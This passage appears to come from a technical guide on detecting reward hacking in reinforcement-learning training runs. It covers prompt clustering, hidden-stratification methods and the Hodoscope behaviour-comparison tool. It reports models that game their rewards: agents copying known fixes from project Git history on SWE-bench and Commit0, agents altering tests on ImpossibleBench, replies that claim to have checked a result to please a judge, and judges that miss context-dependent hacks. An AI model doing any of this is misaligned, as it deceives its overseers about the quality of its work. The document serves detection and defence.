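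The creature words could also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, so a habit rewarded in one round of training can enter the training data for the next. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

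OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about these creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

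### What the persona breakdown missed

The breakdown by personality showed OpenAI where to look, but OpenAI had to compare outputs from the same task to identify the reward signal. The breakdown also drew attention away from the third of "goblin" mentions that came from other responses. A team that stopped at the breakdown could have retired the personality, seen mentions fall, concluded that it had solved the problem, and then been surprised by GPT-5.5.

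An auditor can guard against this by plotting a suspicious behaviour both inside and outside the labelled group, on a scale that shows relative change. The investigation also depended on someone noticing the phrase, and the researcher might not have asked for a count if it had been less memorable.

This was a mild case of reward hacking. OpenAI wanted playful answers, and creature metaphors earned more reward for playfulness than they deserved. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was passing off failed tasks as successes, as it would by exploiting a defective answer parser. The case is relevant here because training over-rewarded a style under one prompt, and that style spread to other prompts.

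Over-rewarded style also appears outside OpenAI. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models, which are trained to score answers, systematically reward or penalise text for resembling the writing of particular language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for one reward model's preferences across 50 pairs of answers, then filtered them using edited versions of the answers. This left six candidate habits, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. Both studies examined reward models directly, so neither establishes that a model trained with them would learn these habits.

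### Hidden groups in medical images

Methods for finding unlabelled groups come largely from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for diagnoses, such as "lung cancer", that cover several visually distinct kinds of case.

Their clearest example was a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected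 patients already being treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether a simple algorithm, k-means, could have found the same group. K-means divides data into k clusters by placing each item with the nearest cluster average. The researchers applied it to the classifier's internal representation of each image, with two to five clusters, and looked for two well-separated clusters with very different error rates. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Anyone who looked through both clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

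The method failed on another dataset, in which a model classified X-rays of limbs as normal or abnormal. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images that showed hardware, and 0.76 on images that showed degenerative joint disease. The clusters barely reflected these differences. Hardware appeared in 29% of images in the high-error cluster and 26% in the low-error cluster, while degenerative joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%, respectively.

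A chest drain is easy to see and the model probably relied on it, so the model's internal representation likely encoded it. Degenerative disease has subtle visual signs. Clustering can't separate groups whose representations are similar, even if their error rates are very different. Prompts present the same difficulty, since a distinctive template should be easy to isolate but a slight change of tone may not be.

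### From prompts to clusters

To cluster prompts, an auditor needs an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Ordinary embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so clustering the raw prompts from 40 environments would roughly reproduce those environments, whose curves the dashboard already shows. The auditor therefore first has to remove the task-specific content from each prompt.

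Where a template inserts a problem into fixed wording, the training software can identify the problem and replace it with a placeholder. For prompts without a template, a language model can write a short description that leaves out the subject matter. The description should cover who appears to be writing, the tone, any stated stakes and the kind of reply requested. One might read "a colleague writes an email, mentions a deadline and asks for a one-line answer". *Clio* (2024), a system for studying how people use an AI assistant, similarly describes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, then embeds the descriptions and clusters them with k-means.

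After clustering, the auditor should check how far the clusters still follow the environments. Counting the environments in a cluster isn't enough, because a few stray prompts inflate the count. A better measure is

effective number of environments = 1 / Σ pₑ²

where pₑ is the share of the cluster's prompts that come from environment e. A cluster with equal shares from 12 environments scores 12. If 90% of its prompts come from one environment and the rest are spread over 11 others, it scores only 1.2. Clusters that score near 1 mostly duplicate a curve that already exists.

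The auditor then measures each cluster's reward gap and its change in pass rate on a fixed set of prompts. The auditor can focus the reference checks on clusters whose pass rates rose more than those of other prompts in the same environments, and also check a few other clusters in case a hack was present from the start.

Finally, someone has to read prompts from the cluster together with the model's answers. The sample should include prompts from the edge of the cluster as well as the most typical ones, because typical prompts alone can make a loose collection look more uniform than it is.

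### A cluster from twelve environments

Suppose the 40-environment run has a fixed set of 25,000 prompts, 625 from each environment. The model attempts each prompt 16 times early in training and 16 times later. An auditor removes the task content from the prompts and groups them into 50 clusters. The table shows three of the clusters, with a comparison row for the third.

| Prompts | Number | Effective number of environments | Pass rate, early to late | Reward gap, early to late |
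|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a diagram | 590 | 1.0 | 35% to 47% | 2 to 2 points |
| Short multiple-choice questions | 1,400 | 6.3 | 52% to 55% | 4 to 4 points |
| Emails from a colleague | 480 | 12.0 | 40% to 70% | 3 to 28 points |
| All other prompts in the same 12 environments as the emails | 7,020 | 12.0 | 40% to 42% | 3 to 3 points |

The pass rate on the diagram questions rose by 12 points while the gap stayed the same, which suggests that the model really got better at them. Nearly all of these questions come from one environment, so that environment's curve would have shown the improvement anyway.

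The email cluster contains 40 prompts from each of 12 environments, or 6.4% of each environment's prompts. The pass rate rises to 70% on the emails and 42% on the other prompts, so each environment's overall rate rises to 0.936 × 42% + 0.064 × 70% = 43.8%. If the emails had improved only as much as the other prompts, the overall rate would have reached 42%. The emails' extra improvement therefore adds 28 points to the cluster's curve but less than two points to each environment's curve.

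Chance is an unlikely explanation. The cluster has 7,680 rollouts in each period, and its 30-point rise is about 13 standard errors after the usual correction for repeated attempts (again with a correlation of 0.5). The auditor estimated the 28-point gap by checking one late rollout from each of 100 email prompts. Its margin of error is about nine points, which still leaves it far above the three points on other prompts.

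The auditor should also look at the emails in each environment separately. Forty prompts are enough to detect a 30-point rise, which would be almost four standard errors. If the rise occurred in only two of the 12 environments, the cause would more likely be something those two share than the email style.

In this example, the email style occurs in all 12 environments. Reading the prompts reveals that the developer used a rewriting tool to vary the wording of several datasets, and that one of the tool's settings turned questions into emails. The model's replies to these emails are short and include a claim that it has checked the result. The 12 environments share a judge that treats this claim as evidence that the answer is right. Grouping by judge would have shown only a modest rise, because the same judge also grades replies to the other 7,020 prompts, which seldom include the claim.

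### What the embedding should capture

Removing task content by hand is imperfect, so an embedding that ignores content would help. The main obstacle is what *StyleDistance* (2024) calls content leakage. Earlier style embeddings learned from examples that differ in subject as well as style, so they partly record the subject. StyleDistance instead uses parallel examples generated by a language model to keep style separate from content.

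Choosing the right embedding for a set of prompts depends partly on testing. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compared four representations by how well they separated pairs of posts by the same student from pairs by different students. StyleDistance gave the clearest separation. An auditor can run a similar test on prompts whose templates are already labelled. Two prompts with the same template from different environments should be closer together than two prompts with different templates from the same environment. If they aren't, the clusters will probably follow the subject matter.

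Another approach is to describe each prompt by named features, such as whether it sets a deadline or requests a table. *CB-SLICE* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers, clustering their errors by human-readable concepts. The clusters are easier to interpret, but they can't reveal a style that isn't on the feature list.

Removing all the content can also hide a problem. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, edited answers to add or remove lists, bold type and other formatting, and measured how a leading open reward model's score changed. Across 512 varied prompts, only bold type raised the score. On 64 prompts that asked for a guide to an everyday task, lists also raised it substantially. Because the effect of lists depended on the kind of request, clustering purely by tone might have missed it. Clustering a second time with the subject left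 in is therefore worthwhile, especially within environments that cover many kinds of request.

### How many clusters, and how stable

Using too few clusters dilutes the measured effect of a hack. If the auditor had divided the 25,000 prompts into 15 clusters, the average cluster would have held about 1,670 prompts. A cluster of that size containing all 480 emails would have risen by about 10 points instead of 30.

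Too many clusters cause the opposite problem. Dividing the prompts into 500 clusters of 50 would split the emails among about ten of them. Each would rise by about 4.3 standard errors, but the threshold for a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the clusters is about 3.9. Random variation would push some of the ten below that threshold, and a reader might not realise that the others belonged together. *Clio* deals with thousands of clusters by arranging them in a hierarchy, which would let an auditor measure the reward gap at several levels.

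Some clustering methods, such as HDBSCAN, don't require the number of clusters in advance. HDBSCAN groups items in dense regions and can leave isolated items unassigned, but the user still has to choose settings such as the minimum cluster size. The study of student texts tried 12 combinations of settings, with minimum cluster sizes from 100 to 200. It chose the combination that best matched unseen posts to existing clusters and used it for every random seed.

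The choice of clustering algorithm may matter less than the representation. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compared k-means, HDBSCAN and several other methods for separating hacked from honest responses. The differences were modest, and the best settings varied from one training step to another, so the researchers used k-means with two clusters. Separating two groups is a simpler problem than finding an unknown number of prompt styles.

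K-means starts from random positions, so a suspicious cluster may vanish when the auditor runs it again. A simple test is to repeat the clustering with ten seeds and, each time, find the cluster that best matches the original. For two clusters A and B, the overlap is

overlap = prompts in both A and B / prompts in either

If the email cluster reappears with an overlap above 0.8 in nine of the ten runs, it is stable enough to investigate. An auditor can also average over the seeds by assigning each prompt its cluster's reward gap in each run and taking the mean. But a stable cluster isn't necessarily useful, because clusters that merely reproduce the environments are likely to be very stable.

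### Whether to cluster on reward as well

So far, the clusters have depended only on the prompts. The alternative is to include the outcome, so that the algorithm looks for prompts that are both similar and similarly rewarded. DOMINO, a method from research on image classifiers, provides a way to do this. Adapted to prompts, it scores how well a prompt fits cluster j as

log(size of j) + log(fit of the embedding to j) + γ · log(share of j with the same outcome)

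The size of j is its share of all prompts, and γ sets the weight of the outcome. Sorting depends only on the prompts' wording at γ = 0 and only on the outcome when γ is very large.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the original method on 1,235 cases with a known hidden group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The method found the group in only 36% of the cases, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

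Whether the outcome helped depended on why the classifier failed. Eyuboglu and colleagues took the ten examples that each method placed most confidently in a group and counted how many belonged to the real hidden group. On photographs where the group was rare in training or had unreliable labels, DOMINO averaged 64%, about twice as high as the next-best method. Where the classifier relied on a misleading association, such as sky in pictures of birds, DOMINO did worse than a naive method that sorted images by their true and predicted labels.

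The choice of embedding also had a large effect. General-purpose embeddings beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 percentage points on photographs, but the difference was much smaller for misleading associations. This may help explain why k-means found the chest drains, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the classifier's own representation and the drains were a misleading association. The internal representation of the model in training might therefore be worth trying as a second option, since a model has to detect a prompt style to exploit it.

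In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) moved closer to what an auditor would need by removing the true labels from DOMINO, so it grouped images using only an embedding and the classifier's predictions. They always used 15 groups and judged the results by performance gap and purity. The performance gap was the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. Purity measured how consistently the members of a group shared a known attribute, such as the patient's sex or a mark on the image.

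The researchers first added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of the images with the disease and on 40%, 30% or 20%, respectively, of those without it, so the classifier could learn to rely on it. They then treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as an unrecorded one. Breaking down accuracy by the lines missed much larger differences caused by the tag. DOMINO received no information about either mark, but the accuracies of its purest groups closely matched the true accuracies of the hidden groups.

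They also compared DOMINO with ordinary breakdowns by recorded attributes on real data. For 22,281 chest X-rays, the breakdowns used 20 attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses. None of these breakdowns revealed a group as weak as those DOMINO found, some of which had accuracy below 60% when most groups were around 90%. On 68,496 images of skin lesions, DOMINO found a group of 738 with only 5% accuracy.

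Comparing 15 groups instead of two or three makes a larger gap more likely by chance, but not nearly this much larger. Dividing the chest X-rays into 15 groups at random would produce a gap of about three points between the best and worst groups. A more serious concern is that DOMINO used the classifier's predictions to form the groups. The skin-lesion group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. To be only 5% accurate on this group, the classifier must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. DOMINO may have found a distinctive kind of lesion that the classifier misreads, or it may mainly have collected lesions that the classifier called malignant, nearly all of which were benign. The researchers found that lesions in a group tended to share visible features such as size and colour, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

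The same problem can easily arise with rewards. Even if passes and failures were random, an algorithm with a large γ would return one cluster of only passing attempts and another of only failing attempts. Bissoto and colleagues limited this by raising γ only until purity was about to fall sharply. An auditor can also hold out half of the prompts, as in a search over logged columns, and assign them to the finished clusters by wording alone.

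Clustering on the prompts alone is the safer starting point. Adding the outcome makes sense as a second pass, particularly for a rare style that would otherwise be merged into a larger cluster. The change in reward or the reward gap is a better outcome than the reward itself, which would mostly separate easy prompts from hard ones.

### How much carries over to language models

Methods that work on image classifiers may not find reward hacks. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for differences between language models, notes that earlier methods of this kind focused mainly on image classification and a few narrow language tasks such as judging sentiment. A prompt can be thousands of words long with only one sentence that sets its style, and an embedding of the whole prompt may barely reflect that sentence.

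The errors are also harder to identify in a training run. Medical researchers usually had a diagnosis for each image, so they could look for groups with many known mistakes. In training, a false positive looks like a success until someone applies a reference check. The auditor therefore looks for groups that do suspiciously well, with reliable evidence of correctness for only a small sample. The model also keeps changing, so a prompt style that was harmless earlier may become a problem.

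*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes simple learned text filters that recognise a model's mistakes. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing MLIR, a language used inside compilers, the best three of 20 filters caught 51.7% of the errors. One filter that looked only for three nonexistent operations matched 35% of the errors. The mistakes were therefore concentrated in a few recognisable patterns, although the filters examined outputs rather than prompts.

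Wang and colleagues organised their search by kind of prompt. For each of 20 topics, a language model proposed features that a reward model might wrongly favour, and other models edited answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred it and a stronger judge model did not. The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven topics, and ten held up on new prompts. In questions about political opinions, for example, the reward model preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search had started from a single typing error in one sampled answer.

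They wrote the topics themselves and generated the prompts, partly because they had struggled to get coherent clusters from public chat datasets. Training prompts may be easier to cluster because many come from templates, but this is a guess. Wang and colleagues also had to group about 250 candidate descriptions by meaning, and found that a language model did this more accurately than embedding-based clustering. An auditor could ask a language model to merge the descriptions of a few hundred small clusters in the same way.

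None of these studies clusters the prompts of a multi-environment training run and then confirms a reward hack in one of the clusters. The procedure is supported only by separate findings about its parts, so an auditor should test it before relying on it, for example by removing the label of a known style, such as a persona, and checking whether clustering recovers that style. Finding no suspicious cluster is weak evidence that a run is free of reward hacks, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can give practitioners a false sense of security.

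### From a cluster to a permanent label

A cluster needs a description before anyone can act on it, and a plausible description may be wrong. In the study of gradient fingerprints, a strong language model labelled each cluster from 16 representative examples. Its judgements were consistent across random seeds but didn't perfectly match the known answers.

Yan and colleagues tested descriptions more thoroughly. They generated hypotheses about how their Diplomacy model had changed during training, then asked language-model judges which of two short excerpts came from later in the run. A hypothesis counted as useful if it made the judges significantly more accurate. Three Diplomacy experts had rated the hypotheses from a language model's summaries as the most helpful, but only 3 of 14 passed this test, compared with 26 of 29 hypotheses built from groups of related features in the text. The short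 excerpts put broad strategic hypotheses at a disadvantage, so the summaries may be better than this result suggests.

People had more trouble with the hypotheses than the language models did. In a test with 32 volunteers, a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28. Several excerpts for the second hypothesis contained no foreign language. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking how often a described style occurs in the cluster.

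The next step is to turn the description into a rule that can be applied to any prompt. For the emails, a text pattern that matches a greeting, a sign-off and a request for a brief reply might be enough. A subtler style may need a small classifier trained on human-labelled examples. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied how to reduce this labelling work for groups of errors in toxic-comment detection. The most effective approach was to have people label the cases where the classifier's predictions were least certain. For several groups, this achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

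The auditor then applies the rule to all 25,000 prompts. Suppose the rule matches the 480 emails in the original cluster and another 130 that the algorithm had put elsewhere. If the reference check also finds a gap of about 28 points in those 130, the description is probably right. If the gap is only three points, the cause is something narrower than the email format, perhaps a particular closing phrase, and the auditor needs to go back to the examples.

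Once the description proves accurate, the style gets its own column in the log and curve on the dashboard. In this case, the simplest label is the rewriting tool's setting, which the software can record whenever it creates a prompt. The text rule is still useful for older rollouts and for emails from other sources.

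## Comparing clusters of model behaviour between groups

Clustering prompts can expose a hack only if the prompts that lead to it are similar, and often they aren't. Many coding environments are built from real software projects. The agent gets a bug report and a copy of the project from before the fix. The copy usually includes the project's history in Git, the standard software for tracking changes. Unless the environment's developer trims that history, it also contains the later fix, which the agent can copy. The bug reports might concern a web framework, an algebra library and an astronomy package, so clustering the prompts wouldn't group them, even though the agent's actions are much the same in all three cases.

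Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how this happened at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, the score of a model in reinforcement learning rose by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark related to SWE-bench, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, so the team suspected a hack and found untrimmed histories in the sandbox images. They found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) adds Terminal-Bench to the affected benchmarks. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, through either the history or web searches.

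Logging the sandbox image might not have helped, because the log would have needed a column for whether the history was trimmed. People are unlikely to add that column before they discover the problem, so until then they can identify the stratum only from the model's behaviour.

### From trajectories to a map of actions

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding shared behaviour without a list of known hacks. The tool takes trajectories, the step-by-step records of what agents did, divided into at least two groups, such as different models on one benchmark or one model on two sets of tasks. It shows a human reviewer which actions are unusually common in one group, but doesn't classify any of them as hacks.

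The software first splits each trajectory into actions. An action is a single tool call, such as opening a file or running the tests, and the tool's response. A language model then summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The summaries leave out the names of projects, files and functions, so reading part of a Django file and reading part of a SymPy file both become "read a range of lines from a source file". If the names stayed in, actions could cluster by project, much as raw prompts cluster by subject. Zhong and colleagues tuned the summary instructions on 19 actions, none of which involved hacking.

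Next, an embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. Hodoscope temporarily duplicates actions from the smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.

The software then estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every action and averages the hills within the group. Because this is an average, a group with more actions doesn't automatically have a higher density. For group g at point p, the density difference is

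Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] · Σ f_h(p)

where f_g is the density of group g, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every other group h. In words, it is the group's own density at that point minus the average density of the other groups. If three models have densities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.02 at some point, the difference for the first model is 0.09 − 0.015 = 0.075. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue, and a reviewer can click any point to read the original action.

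Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It starts with the action where the group's density difference is largest, then repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

The weight increases with the density difference. Because of the distance, the reviewer doesn't have to read twenty near-copies of one command before seeing anything else.

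### Three tests on finished evaluations

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on about 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. In one of them, Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark has removed from real software libraries. The researchers compared 15 models and found a cluster of actions distinctive of one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. The model was searching the project history for the removed code and copying it, a flaw nobody had reported before.

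OpenHands, the organisation that had run the evaluations, fixed the setup so that it copied each project without its earlier history, then ran the models again (Neubig, 2026, *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*).

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
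| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All ten scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the evaluation probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight successes and each of the other models lost two. A loss of two tasks could be chance for any one model, since agents don't solve the same tasks every time. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because its score fell further, it took almost four times as long after the repair, and its trajectories show the copying directly.

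The second test used a known flaw. The first evaluation of IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench had used outdated sandbox images whose project histories contained the future fixes. Zhong and colleagues compared the model's actions with those of four other models. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions (2.0%) listed the project history, but they formed a cluster that a reviewer could find within minutes. Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future history from the images.

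The third test compared sets of tasks instead of models. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, and the researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. Several clusters appeared only on the impossible tasks, including changes to the tests and special-case code whose only purpose was to satisfy them. Finding the full range of these strategies took 12 actions, more than either of the other investigations. Each of the three investigations took under ten minutes.

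All of this data comes from evaluations of finished models. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the tool on data from training, where the model's behaviour changes from step to step.

### How much reading it saves

To measure how much reading the method would save, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read, in the suggested order, before reaching the first confirmed hack. They removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The figures are averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

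| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without group differences | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Reviewing actions in a random order took 6 to 23 times as long as using Hodoscope. The difference was largest on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of the actions were clear-cut hacks, compared with 17.3% for MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0.

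Comparing groups made a big difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, the hack formed such a dense cluster that a reviewer who started with the suspect model's most common kinds of action would have found it about as quickly without the comparison. The figure of 62 is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 72. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where the tool did no better than a random order without them.

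HDBSCAN, which an auditor might also use to cluster prompts, did worse than Hodoscope in every test. The researchers used it to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. They chose its minimum cluster size using the correct answers, which gave it an unfair advantage. The best sizes were 128, 256 and 2, so a real auditor would have had little chance of guessing them. HDBSCAN ranks a single odd command as highly as a new behaviour that the group repeats, while Hodoscope's density difference favours areas where the suspect group's own actions are concentrated.

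The counts are somewhat optimistic because they apply only when the reviewer is already looking at the right group. On Commit0, a reviewer with no particular suspicion might have to read the top action from each of 15 models. Any look at the project history also counts as a confirmed hack, but developers have honest reasons to read it, so in practice the reviewer would have to read what the agent did next. Even so, the reviewer would have to read only a few dozen actions.

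Summarising the actions is the main expense. Zhong and colleagues spent about $35 on 11,855 actions, or 0.3 cents each. If each of the 40,000 rollouts in one logging window of the 40-environment run had 25 actions, summarising all of them would cost about $3,000. Summarising a sample would be enough for most purposes, and the results with older language models suggest that cheaper models would be good enough.

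Many rollouts in a mixed run contain no tool calls. An auditor could split a mathematics answer into paragraphs or reasoning steps and treat those as actions, but Zhong and colleagues tested only agents that use tools.

### Choosing the groups in a training run

Since dashboards already divide rollouts by environment, it would be natural to compare the actions in one environment with those in the rest. For a hack that cuts across environments, this can fail completely. Suppose half of the rollouts in each of the 40 environments use a sandbox image that exposes the answers. Early in training, 1% of the actions in those rollouts look up an answer. Later, 10% do. The other rollouts have no answers to look up. If all rollouts have the same number of actions and half of them earn a reward, the comparisons might look like this:

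| Comparison | Lookups in the first group | Lookups in the second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment against the other 39, late in training | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Late against early checkpoint | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points |
| Flawed image against other images, late in training | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Rewarded against unrewarded attempts, late in training | 8% | 2% | 6 points |

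Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting one group's density from another's removes any behaviour that is equally common in every group. The reviewer then has to rely on how common the behaviour is overall, as in the version of Hodoscope without group differences, which needed 62 actions instead of 4 on ImpossibleBench.

Jain's results show a similar pattern in real models. Jain reran two benchmarks after sealing the project history and blocking most internet access. Claude Opus 4.6's scores fell by less than one point on both. The newer Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell by 9.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14.1 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditor who compared the newer model's behaviour on the two benchmarks would have found answer lookups on both, while comparing the two models would have exposed the change. The two models are separate releases, not checkpoints from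 one run, but the same reasoning applies.

Comparing late with early checkpoints is therefore the best default for finding a hack that has spread widely. As with pass rates, both checkpoints should attempt the same prompts. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on code repair, terminal work and office tasks, then added software feature development and gave it 35% of the rollout capacity. Comparing the raw logs from the two stages would mostly highlight the ordinary actions involved in building features.

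Even with the same prompts, this comparison also picks up everything the model has legitimately learned, so many of the red areas on the map will be harmless. It misses hacks that were already common in the starting model, but comparing that model with a different one may reveal them. Yan and colleagues found the duplicate Diplomacy messages by studying how behaviour changed over training, although they had only one environment and a few runs.

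Changes in rollout length can also distort the comparison. Suppose early rollouts have 20 actions each and 30% of them include the hack, a single lookup, while late rollouts have 60 actions each and 60% include it. The share of rollouts with the hack has doubled, but the hack's share of all actions has fallen from 1.5% to 1%. An auditor should therefore count both the actions in a cluster and the rollouts that contain them.

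Comparing one component with the rest gives the largest difference in the table, but only because the log identified the flawed image. This comparison works best within a single environment. For example, an auditor could compare physics rollouts that use the last-line parser with physics rollouts that use another. Across environments, the map will mainly show that physics and coding require different actions.

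Comparing rewarded with unrewarded attempts helps show which shortcuts lead to reward. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed a coding model's training rollouts for known shortcuts. Overall, 60% of attempts passed. Attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time, so this behaviour appeared in about 5.2% of rewarded attempts and 3.0% of unrewarded ones. Searching the project history was much more common, occurring in 21% of attempts, but only 57% of those passed. The team had already removed later changes from the histories, so these searches had little to find.

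This doesn't prove that searching the history is useless, because a model may do it mostly on hard tasks. As with summary tables, it is fairer to compare attempts at the same task.

A shortcut can also be very common without adding much to the score. Jain used an AI agent to audit 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro and concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. Those cases amount to about 55% of all tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points when the fixes became harder to reach. The model could apparently have solved many of these tasks without the known fix. The size of a behavioural cluster is therefore a poor estimate of how much false reward it produced.

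Any of these comparisons needs enough trajectories as well as enough actions, because actions in the same trajectory aren't independent. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compared 16 successful and 16 unsuccessful attempts at SWE-bench tasks, with 2,289 labelled behaviours. In the last three turns, reflection made up 9.5% of behaviours in unsuccessful attempts and 2.8% in successful ones. Resampling whole trajectories to estimate the uncertainty gave a wide likely range for the difference, from 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points.

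### Showing a judge several trajectories at once

A language model could read far more trajectories than a person, but it may miss a hack that nobody has described to it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching the project history for the answer. Claude rated the search as routine and identified the problem only when the prompt described the known exploit.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests whether comparison also helps a judge. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding conversations: 249 are honest, and 268 contain one or more of 54 kinds of hack. Claude generated the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. Judges saw the conversations either one at a time or in sets of five or ten.

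GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a detection rate of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on sets. These rates are macro F1 scores, which average a judge's performance on hacked and honest trajectories, not percentages of hacks found. A judge guessing at random on an evenly mixed collection would score about 50%. Scores on single trajectories were low partly because the judges were too cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest trajectory but missed many hacks, and it improved the most when given sets of ten, by 34 points.

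Deshpande and colleagues also scored how well the judges identified the kind of hack. Most of the improvement came from increasing the set from one trajectory to five, and going from five to ten added less. All the judges did better as the share of honest trajectories in the set rose from 25% to 90%.

During a training run, a successful hack may eventually appear in most attempts at a prompt, so a judge given only those attempts has few honest ones for comparison. Adding attempts from an early checkpoint might restore the contrast, for the same reason that an early checkpoint is a good comparison group for Hodoscope, although TRACE didn't test this.

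The improvement might not be as large in training. The published prompt has the judge compare multiple trajectories and find outliers. If the researchers also used it for single trajectories, some of the improvement may have come from giving the judge a task that matched its instructions. Also, GRPO produces repeated attempts at one task, whereas the sets probably didn't contain any, because each conversation has its own invented scenario.

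The judges were also much better at naming some hacks than others, scoring between 0.6 and 0.95 on mechanical hacks such as altering tests, but between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that depend on context, including leaked information and misuse of tools. Searching a project history for the answer also depends on context, so a judge may be least reliable on the hacks that Hodoscope found most easily.

Clustering and a judge can work together. Zhong and colleagues took six examples from Hodoscope's clusters on ImpossibleBench and added them to a judge's prompt. This raised the AUC of GPT-4o-mini from 0.62 to 0.68 and that of GPT-4.1 from 0.68 to 0.71. But the AUC of GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.97 to 0.93. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of hacks it caught fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples made it worse at detecting other kinds of hack. An auditor who adds examples to a judge's prompt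 should therefore test the old and new prompts on the same labelled trajectories before switching.

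## Confirming a suspected hack and repairing the shared component

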